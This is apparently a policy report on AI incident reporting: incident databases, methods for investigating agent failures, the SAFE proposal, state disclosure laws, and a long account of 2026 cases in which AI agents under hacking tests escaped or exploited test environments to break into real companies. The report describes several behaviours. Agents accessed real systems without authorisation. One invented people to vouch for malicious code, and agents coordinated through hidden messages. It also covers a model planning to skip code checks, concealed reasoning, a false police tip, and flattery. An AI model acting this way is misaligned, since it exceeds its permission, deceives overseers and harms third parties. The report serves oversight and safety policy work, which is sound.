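The AIID figure comes from *The AI Incident Database* (2025), a VCU library guide to the site. The AIAAIC figure and the access terms come from an undated description of the repository, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, so both may have changed.

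A legal duty to report can bring in far more incidents than any of these totals. NHTSA expects nearly 9,600 crash reports a year about automated and partly automated vehicles alone, while the AIID took about seven years to collect 1,200 incidents involving AI of every kind. Many of NHTSA's reports describe minor collisions that no journalist would cover.

The databases are also difficult to merge. *Why We Need to Know More* compared their fields in 2022 and found that the AIID gave the dates on which an incident began and ended, while AIAAIC gave only the year. The AIID had separate fields for the system's developer and the party responsible for it, and AIAAIC had one for the operator. A researcher combining the two would have had to discard the extra detail or look up what was missing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025)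 reported much the same problem.

### Which near misses count

The AIID has published the most detailed rules. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether there was a specific event, whether it involved an identifiable AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether harm or credible near harm followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. The system's role is sufficient if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it, even if something else was the main cause.

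The rule for near harm is narrower than the usual idea of a near miss, because an event qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, editors can record it. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually leave it out, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

In aviation, incidents in which safeguards work as designed are valuable evidence. For example, the collision-avoidance instructions that airline pilots received near Reagan Airport were among the clearest signs that the helicopter route was dangerous.

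The AIID also normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, and attacks that have been demonstrated but not used to cause harm. Its editors can record a newly discovered weakness separately, as an "issue". These exclusions suit a history of real-world harm, but they remove much of the information developers could most usefully share with one another. If an AI agent started to break out of a test environment, for example, whether that counted as near harm might depend on whether an engineer or an automatic cut-off stopped it. The editors would also have to learn of the event before they could consider it.

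### One death in two databases

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October, and the case later settled. An OECD article about AI incident reporting links to entries on the case in both the AIID and the OECD's monitor.

The AIID's rules count the death as one incident, dated to the day it happened if the sources establish that day. The lawsuit, the settlement and any later news become further reports under the same incident. The monitor builds its entries from groups of news articles, so its dates tend to follow the coverage. If a case returns to the news a year later, the software may start a second entry. A researcher could therefore count one event in the AIID and two in the monitor, with no obvious mistake in either database.

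The two databases also describe the people and companies involved differently. The AIID has separate fields for the developer and the deployer, and Character.AI was both. The AIID's editors prefer to describe victims as a group, and name a person only when that person is central to the event. The monitor sorts those affected into broad groups, such as children or consumers, which makes it easier to compare many events but gives less information about the Character.AI incident.

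The AIID's title describes the chatbot only as having "allegedly influenced" the boy "amid claims of missing guardrails", which was the family's case against the company. The monitor's categories mostly describe the harm and its setting rather than its cause. Neither database has the company's complete chat logs or safety filter settings, so an engineer at another chatbot company would learn what to worry about but not which safeguard failed, or whether a working safeguard would have prevented the harm.

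### What the press misses

Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID probably overrepresents wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and underrepresents harms inside private organisations or in routine administration. Newspapers will report on a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but if an agent corrupts a supplier's accounts, the supplier and the developer may both prefer not to disclose it.

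The number of entries also depends on how much time a few people spend submitting reports. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most submitters had sent only one. The most prolific were current or former AIID editors.

Comparing two databases that both rely on press reports can't show how many events both have missed. Capture–recapture, the method that could correct carmakers' crash counts with insurance records, needs lists that are roughly independent. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen and the press reports 100 of them. Two databases each record 80 of the 100, and 64 events appear in both. The standard calculation (80 × 80 ÷ 64) gives a total of 100, which is the number of events the press reported and leaves out the other 900. An independent list would have to come from a source other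 than the press, such as insurers, hospitals or the developers' own logs.

Since 2023, the AIID has tried to fill some of the gaps by tagging official responses from companies. A response must at least acknowledge the incident, and can also explain what happened and what the company is doing to prevent a repeat. As of March 2025, only 5.8% of the incidents added since the tagging began had a response.

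McGregor writes that companies and governments have not collected and shared incidents too "in the way we hoped." One reason McGregor gives is that a frank written account of harm can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Companies do keep similar information under other names, such as bug reports and user complaints, so a rule that covered only documents labelled "incidents" could miss much of what they know.

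### The evidence an agent investigation needs

Missing detail matters even more when the system is an AI agent, because the agent may read dozens of documents and use several tools before anything visibly goes wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use to trace the chain of causes behind an accident.

An AI agent's design can make certain failures more likely, through its training data, training method, standing instructions or the software around the model (the scaffolding). The circumstances of the task, including the user's request, the tools and the information available, can then set off a failure. Finally, the agent makes an error in what it notices, understands, decides or does.

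To test these explanations, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system, access to the system itself, and information about the agent's tools. If an agent emailed a company's customer list to a stranger, an accurate news story about the leak could be consistent with every cause in this table.

| Possible cause | Evidence that could confirm it | Who is likely to have it |
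|---|---|---|
| A web page contained hidden instructions | A log of everything the agent read | The company running the agent |
| The user's request was ambiguous | The full request and any earlier messages | The user or the company running the agent |
| A tool's description contained malicious instructions | The description as it stood that day | The tool's provider |
| The scaffolding did not check the recipient's address | The code and its error messages | Whoever built the agent |
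| Training had rewarded finishing tasks over asking permission | Training records, or access to the model to repeat the task | The model's developer |

The fix depends on which of these was the cause. Blocking the web page would address the first cause but not the last. What competitors can learn also depends on the cause. Another developer's agents might visit the same web page or use the same tool, but a coding error in one company's scaffolding may not affect anyone else.

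The most revealing log is often the agent's chain of thought, where it reasons and plans before acting. During one OpenAI test, an agent explicitly planned in its chain of thought to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which training a model not to have such thoughts led it to hide the behaviour instead. Matias and Zhang argue that some training methods even give models an incentive to mislead incident investigators. Investigators therefore need a record of what the agent did, even when they have a record of its reasoning.

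Even a developer with full access to its own records can't always determine what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had the model and the training records, but could say only that several changes, which had looked beneficial individually, "may have played a part" in combination. A database editor working from news stories would have been even less able to isolate the cause.

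Public databases can't solve this just by adding fields to their forms, because an agent's logs may contain private messages, passwords and working instructions for an attack, which nobody should publish. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. This requires a body with the right to request that information and a way to protect it, as the NTSB has in aviation.

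### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The AIID has grown quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported over 750 incidents, Richards and colleagues downloaded 962 in March 2025, and the total passed 1,200 later that year. AI may be becoming more dangerous, but the count alone can't establish that.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI agents carry out | 10 million | 40 million |
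| Tasks that cause harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of those that the press reports | 1% | 2% |
| Entries in the database | 10 | 40 |

The database has four times as many entries in the second year, although each task is half as likely to cause harm. Total harm has doubled, a much smaller increase than the count suggests. The count can also hide an increase in harm. If journalists lost interest in AI failures and reported only 0.5% of them in the second year, the database would have 10 entries in both years even though the number of harmful events doubled. This could easily happen with deepfake scams, since the first one in a country is more likely to make the news than the thousandth.

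Late reports distort the counts for the most recent months, as they do in the crash files. The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of the delays. Its editors also merge duplicate company names and correct old records, which can change a company's total without any new event.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. In one set of incidents from the AI Incident Database that researchers have annotated in detail, Google is listed as the developer in 18 and Amazon in 6. Google may have had more AI products that the public could see and journalists could test. Comparing the two would require exposure data, meaning how much people used each company's systems, which the companies could supply. It would also require knowing how likely each failure was to become news. This is a form of the detection problem in the Level 2 crash files, except that detection here depends on journalists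 rather than a car's equipment.

### What researchers have learned from the entries

The study by Richards and colleagues is one of the most thorough attempts to learn from the AIID in its current form. Because press reports rarely explain technical failures, they examined who takes responsibility after an incident. They sorted all 962 incidents by developer, deployer and the groups harmed, which ranged from users and employees to wildlife. They then read the 163 reports tagged as responses, which belonged to 48 incidents, and compared incidents that had drawn a response with similar ones that had not.

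Companies that were easy to identify were no more likely to answer for the harm. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and operated the system. Deepfakes by unknown people, however, led to some of the strongest demands for new laws. There was also tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

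These findings deserve some caution, because 48 incidents are only 5% of the total and editors didn't tag responses systematically until 2023. A company that repaired a fault without announcing it would look the same as one that did nothing. The deepfake result also compares different things, since an unknown culprit can't issue a statement and people turn to lawmakers instead. Still, the study is good evidence that bad publicity does not reliably make companies explain their failures, which strengthens the case for a law.

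*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classified 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the AIAAIC Repository by cause, responsible party, source of disclosure and impact. It found that AI developers and users report too little, and traced many incidents to poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law. These findings are useful to regulators and managers, but an engineer would need to know more about the decisions.

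Other researchers have classified the AIID's entries by type of risk, and each group is responsible for the scheme it contributed. One scheme automatically assigns categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository. It puts 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, 261 under AI system safety failures and limitations, and 219 under discrimination and toxicity. The MIT AI Risk Repository also offers a tracker that sorts the incidents by year and severity. The large share of misuse matters for pooling because an image generator can work exactly as its developer intended and still produce a deepfake for a fraudster. There may be no malfunction to repair in such cases, but developers could share ways to detect these customers.

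The most detailed engineering lessons have come from events that others had already investigated. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Macrae of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, which identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's organisation and culture. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published extensive reports on the crash. Most AIID incidents have no such reports.

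McGregor credits the AIID with helping researchers, teachers and engineers build safer systems, and notes that The Guardian used its analysis in reporting on the scale of deepfake fraud. One machine learning course used the database as teaching material, and students left with a stronger sense of urgency about AI harms. But McGregor does not identify a fault that a developer fixed because of an entry about a rival. Developers may have made such fixes without publicizing them, as carmakers reading NHTSA's files may have.

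### Attempts at a common format

In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria cover the event and its harms, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system. Countries can adopt the framework while keeping their own laws about who must report. McGregor says that the framework built on earlier work that the AIID contributed to, and that it led ETSI, a European standards body, and ISO, an international one, to work on incident standards.

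A common format would let researchers combine records without guessing whether "operator" in one country's records means the same as "deployer" in another's. It would also make gaps easier to see, since a blank field for the model version stands out more than its absence from a news story. But people can only record what they know, so an entry on the customer-list leak based on a journalist's account would leave the important fields blank in any format.

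Safety specialists and security specialists also want different information from a report. The OECD article explains that security teams need to know how an attacker could cause a harmful event and what capabilities the attacker would need. They normally act on a weakness before anyone exploits it, but the AIID would classify an unexploited weakness as an issue, not an incident. McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, for which reporting practices already exist, and to label the data clearly so nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm.

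Matias and Zhang wrote in October 2026 that no standards existed for AI incidents and that transparency efforts would be unreliable without them.

A separate project, FLARE-AI, offers a single form for reporting flaws that can go to several recipients. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes how a researcher who finds a flaw may face several inboxes with incompatible forms, and how telling one developer does not help another learn of it sooner. The shared form could spread lessons between rivals without asking either to admit anything, though only for flaws that outsiders find.

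### The SAFE proposal for AI agents

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect the private evidence that public databases lack. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft proposal on August 4 on behalf of participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open tools for AI security. SAFE would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations, possibly with tests and detection rules that other companies could run on their own systems.

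According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that accessed someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so an agent that attacks a real company while believing it is in a simulation has still caused a reportable incident.

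Cybersecurity Dive and Axios between them give these deadlines:

| When | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| Within 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Within 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| Within 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Report on repairs |

Members would also have to preserve evidence. TinyFish (2026), a commentary on the draft, lists nine categories, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. These overlap heavily with the activity logs and tool information that Ezell and colleagues recommend. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software through which a model uses its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison suits the agent's actions, but a harness does not record how the developer trained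 the model.

That gap would be hard to close without the leading labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A member that runs an agent on one of their models could give SAFE the agent's logs and permissions, but would usually know little about how the model was trained. SAFE might then recommend tighter permissions, which could help every company using similar agents but would not fix the fault in the model.

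Support for SAFE is also less firm than the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance suggests. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, and Axios describes a coalition of that size as proposing SAFE, but the Linux Foundation attributes the draft to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. The foundation also invited anyone to suggest changes. Joining the alliance does not commit an organisation to reporting incidents. In early September, the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

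The draft takes NASA's aviation reporting system as a model but leaves out its protection from penalties. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbor. TinyFish doubts that companies will report without such protection. It also objects that reports would go to the alliance itself instead of an independent body such as NASA. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE should have independent governance and that no single vendor should control its findings, so the second objection may be premature.

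Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams have long exchanged information about attackers. But those warnings describe someone else's misconduct, while a SAFE report would often describe the reporting company's own agent breaking into another company's system. Companies with more to report would therefore have more to lose by taking part, and a voluntary scheme would let them stay out.

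## How one lab's disclosure in July 2026 led others to search their records

AI developers had begun to learn of one another's incidents in a less organised way before the Linux Foundation announced the SAFE draft on August 4, 2026. In July, OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic, a direct competitor, then searched its own records and found three break-ins it had not known about. The search also exposed a fault at a testing company that worked for several developers. No other known case comes as close to showing that one AI developer's report can reveal failures at another.

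### From the breach to the search

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log, but the company did not yet know which model was responsible.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had reduced the safeguards on several models, including an unreleased one, to test how well they could hack. OpenAI intended the models to stay in a sealed test environment without open internet access, but they found a way out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

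OpenAI had missed several chances to discover the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates an early case of unauthorised internet access to May 26, and an internal team noticed such access late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July the agents caused an outage. The people who handled it closed one of the agents' routes and let testing resume, but their leaders did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

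OpenAI's agents attacked systems outside the company from about July 9 to July 13. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI started investigating after a security alert on July 19 and connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day. Hugging Face's announcement probably helped OpenAI make the connection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

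Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement. It found suspicious records and stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. It notified the organisations involved on July 27. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which credits OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the review and encourages other labs to carry out their own.

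### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of them. The earliest case was in April.

All six runs used a test environment operated by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for several developers. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

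In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database that held several hundred rows of its data. In a fifth run, Claude put harmful software online, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used what it obtained there to go further into that company's systems. In the sixth, Claude broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped after working out that the target was real.

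Hugging Face had itself detected the intruder, so OpenAI's failure would have become public in some form even if OpenAI had stayed silent. Anthropic's failures might not have become public without its disclosure, because neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not a general failure rate for Claude. Four of the six shared one scenario and one unlucky choice of name, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to four independent ones. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives one in 47,000. Even if the runs were a random sample, the 95% range for only three events would be from about one in 16,000 to one in 228,000.

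Anthropic chose cybersecurity tests rather than a random sample of runs. In these tests, it had asked Claude to attack something and had removed safeguards that protect the public version. Ordinary users do neither, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. It may also greatly understate the risk when a model under test can get online. Anthropic did not report how many runs had a live internet connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be 6 in 1,000.

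### One tester, several developers

Irregular learned of the open connection from Anthropic's review. On July 29, two days after Anthropic contacted it, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on August 4. In one test, an OpenAI model had broken into a real website because the site's address matched the name of the fictional target, much as in Anthropic's case. Meta and Google had also used Irregular, and each had a similar incident. Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July.

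This private route resembles pooling more than OpenAI's public statement does. One developer found a fault and told an outside company that also worked for its rivals. That company told the rivals which of their models had done the same thing. The information was useful to all of them because the fault came from Irregular's test environment, even though each developer had built its own model.

The common cause was partly miscommunication. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side could assume that the other had arranged things differently. A developer reading only its own records might have treated this as an isolated mix-up, but the same mix-up at four developers pointed to a problem in how the industry arranged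 its tests.

The developers were much less consistent about telling the public. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported Meta's incident, citing unnamed sources, one of whom said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta then confirmed that its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service and blamed Irregular's configuration, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

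Google stayed silent for longer. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies in May, during Irregular's tests. Google learned of this in July but confirmed it only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. According to the newspaper, as quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), Google reasoned that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it recognised a real company. Google also did not consider the behaviour a case of misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

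Google's explanation is a reasonable argument for treating its incidents as less serious than OpenAI's, but a weaker one for keeping them from other developers, who could have learned from a model that recognised its mistake and stopped. Google's three cases would have added to the evidence from Anthropic, which had reported the same behaviour in its newest model but warned that three incidents were too few to show that more advanced models behave better.

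Outsiders could not tell how many other developers were involved. On August 7, Mercer (2026) reported in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* that the company would not say. Irregular later said it had already notified Google by then. It may have owed its clients confidentiality, as is normal for a contractor. But outsiders could not tell whether a developer that made no statement had searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never searched.

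### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found its own incident without help from a developer's disclosure. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test and stopped the test within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

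Ten runs in 122 is about one in 12, or roughly 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review. Most of that difference probably comes from the test conditions. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and, in some runs, made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. A failure rate means little without a description of the test, and these two rates can't be used to judge whether one organisation's models or tests are safer.

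OpenAI's public warning did not prevent the unauthorised actions in AISI's test, which began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's statement and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It might have thought OpenAI's experience irrelevant, because OpenAI's agents had escaped a sealed environment and AISI's allowed internet access by design. Anthropic had not yet published anything when AISI's test started.

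Engineers can learn more from the OpenAI and AISI accounts together than from either alone. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on an improvised message board. AISI also suspected that near-impossible tasks had led agents to break the rules, though some did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In both sets of tests, agents working separately left messages for one another. Pooling incident data is useful only if rival systems share weaknesses. These similar failures, by two developers' models in environments run by different organisations, suggest that they share at least some, though both examples come from hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

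### Later discoveries and the delays before them

More incidents came to light in the autumn. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six, along with a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Willison describes others found by independent researchers, who traced OpenAI agents to public wikis and to an undisclosed attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, along with failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool. The edits seem to have started on May 12, almost five months before the foundation's findings became public.

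On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a group of incidents unrelated to hacking tests. In one, it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. In another incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the model sent it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay.

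Anthropic's July review had not found these incidents. It covered only cybersecurity tests, because OpenAI's failure had happened in one. A rival's report can help a developer decide where to look, but it can also lead the developer to search too narrowly. By the time of the August visa applications, Anthropic already knew that models under test might mistake real systems for simulated ones.

Reports like these involve three separate dates: when the event happened, when the responsible organisation detected it, and when it notified the people affected.

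| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 19–20 | By July 21, though Hugging Face had already found the intrusion | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | July 23–24 | July 27, with one organisation still out of reach on July 30 | July 30 |
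| Google's three break-ins | May | Late July | No date given | September 18 |
| AISI's test | July 25–28 | July 28 | By August 4 for GitHub, which hosted the software project | August 4 |
| Anthropic's false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October 9 |

Anthropic's break-ins took up to three months to detect, and notice took only three days more. Most of the delay in the police tip also came before detection. A legal deadline that ran from discovery, as NHTSA's does for crashes, would have shortened only the time between detection and notice, which was the smaller part of both delays. Google is the exception, because about seven weeks passed between Irregular's notice and Google's public confirmation.

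AISI detected its incident within three days because its staff were monitoring traffic leaving its systems. It still considered this too slow, since the monitoring was general and nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI took another six days to tell OpenAI about the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the organisations changed

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic responded to its review by pausing outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It used the time to add live monitoring and strengthen its test environments. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the training later resumed, but some of the riskiest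 environments stayed closed until Anthropic had reviewed them or updated its monitoring.

OpenAI restricted access to the unreleased model, committed to pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed the release of another model, Astra. It had found that training sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits, which may have encouraged the behaviour seen at Hugging Face. That finding could be among the most useful for competitors that train models in similar ways. They received it on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI's first statement.

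AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and has begun auditing past tests for incidents it might have missed. OpenAI said it would review its rules for outside testing, including how quickly testers must report incidents. Irregular fixed the known faults and started work on a paper about safe testing, which OpenAI planned to contribute to.

On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published their own investigation of OpenAI's incident. Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts from its July incidents, and AISI was also arranging a METR review. If both of those reviews go ahead, METR will have studied incidents at three organisations that can't see one another's full records, and could compare causes across them. But it depends on their cooperation because, unlike the NTSB, it can't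 demand evidence.

### Would Anthropic have searched anyway?

Anthropic's explanation that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review is convincing. Anthropic began the review two days after OpenAI's statement and searched for the same kind of failure. Within two days of starting, it found the earliest break-in, which had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had a reason to draw attention to its rival, whose incident was more serious, and its post lists several ways its own incidents were milder. But by crediting OpenAI, it also admitted that it had not examined its records properly before.

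Someone might still have found the incidents later without OpenAI's statement. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it, which could have led any careful developer to check its own tests. Irregular might have noticed the open connection, or one of the victims might have traced an attack back to it. OpenAI's statement almost certainly led to an earlier discovery, but nobody can say how much earlier. Even a few weeks' delay would have mattered while models were still running in a test environment with an open connection.

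OpenAI's victim had also already gone public and contacted law enforcement, so the case is weak evidence that developers will volunteer failures nobody else knows about. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence because the victims it reached had noticed nothing, though it had to tell them and Irregular something. Google received much the same news from Irregular and chose to say nothing publicly.

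OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sealed environment, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. Despite this difference, and although OpenAI's first statement contained few technical details, it was enough to prompt a useful search at Anthropic. This weakens the objection that reports lose their value once a company removes its secrets from them. But Anthropic might not have reviewed 141,006 runs if an unnamed developer had reported an unspecified incident.

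### What a mandate would have changed

A duty to report only to government might have changed very little. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that state laws arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and that they require little more than a date and a short summary when a report is due. A bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's statement would require reports only for events outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Even if a law had covered the breach, a confidential report to a state agency would not have prompted Anthropic to search its records unless the agency passed on the warning. Anthropic searched in response to a public statement, and the other developers heard from Irregular.

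A duty to warn other developers could have had a larger effect if it had covered near misses. In late May, about eight weeks before Anthropic began its review, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A warning then might have led Anthropic to find its April break-in in June and close the connection before some of the later incidents. But the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage did not know the significance of the May observation, so a mandate would have helped only if it had also improved reporting inside OpenAI.

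Required sharing would also have forced Google and Meta to tell competitors. The immediate benefit might have been small, because Irregular had already warned its affected clients. Developers that used other testers would have gained more, because they had to rely on whatever the affected companies chose to publish and could not know in August that Google's models had made the same mistake.

A mandate could reduce the disadvantage of disclosing incidents, because the most forthcoming developers would stand out less if every developer had to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about its incident, though it also expressed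 appreciation for the company's preliminary findings. Google, which had told the public nothing, faced no public questions about its break-ins until September.

A mandate could also discourage voluntary searches like Anthropic's. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to submit anonymous, combined reports so that they do not suffer for finding problems. They also suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments so that companies can't avoid reporting by skipping the assessments.

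Lawmakers could apply the same reasoning to warnings from rivals. A developer that received a report of a serious failure would have to check its own recent records for anything similar, then tell the pool how many records it checked and what it found. Anthropic did almost exactly this in a week. Such a rule would have produced comparable answers from Google, Meta and every other member by early August, including those that found nothing.

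## Which AI incidents the law requires developers to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers of advanced AI to report certain incidents to government. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. The US definitions leave out most of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, and no law yet requires a developer to search its records after a rival's failure.

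### Four categories of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

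New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

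All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI point out. The definition has four categories.

| Category | What must have happened | An event that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone gained access to, altered or took a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this led to death or injury | A spy copies the weights, and nobody is hurt |
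| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" came true and caused harm | A model's cyberattack causes $200 million of damage |
| Loss of control | The developer lost control of a frontier model, and this caused death or injury | An agent breaks into a company and deletes its files |
| Deception | A frontier model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | An agent deceives a stranger |

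A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

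Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would learn little from a law limited to mass casualties or huge losses. If an AI system killed 50 people, the state would almost certainly find out without a required report. It could learn much more from the failures that come before such a disaster, but the definition leaves out nearly all of them.

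The reports can be very short. California and New York require the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer doesn't have to explain the cause, supply logs or describe a repair.

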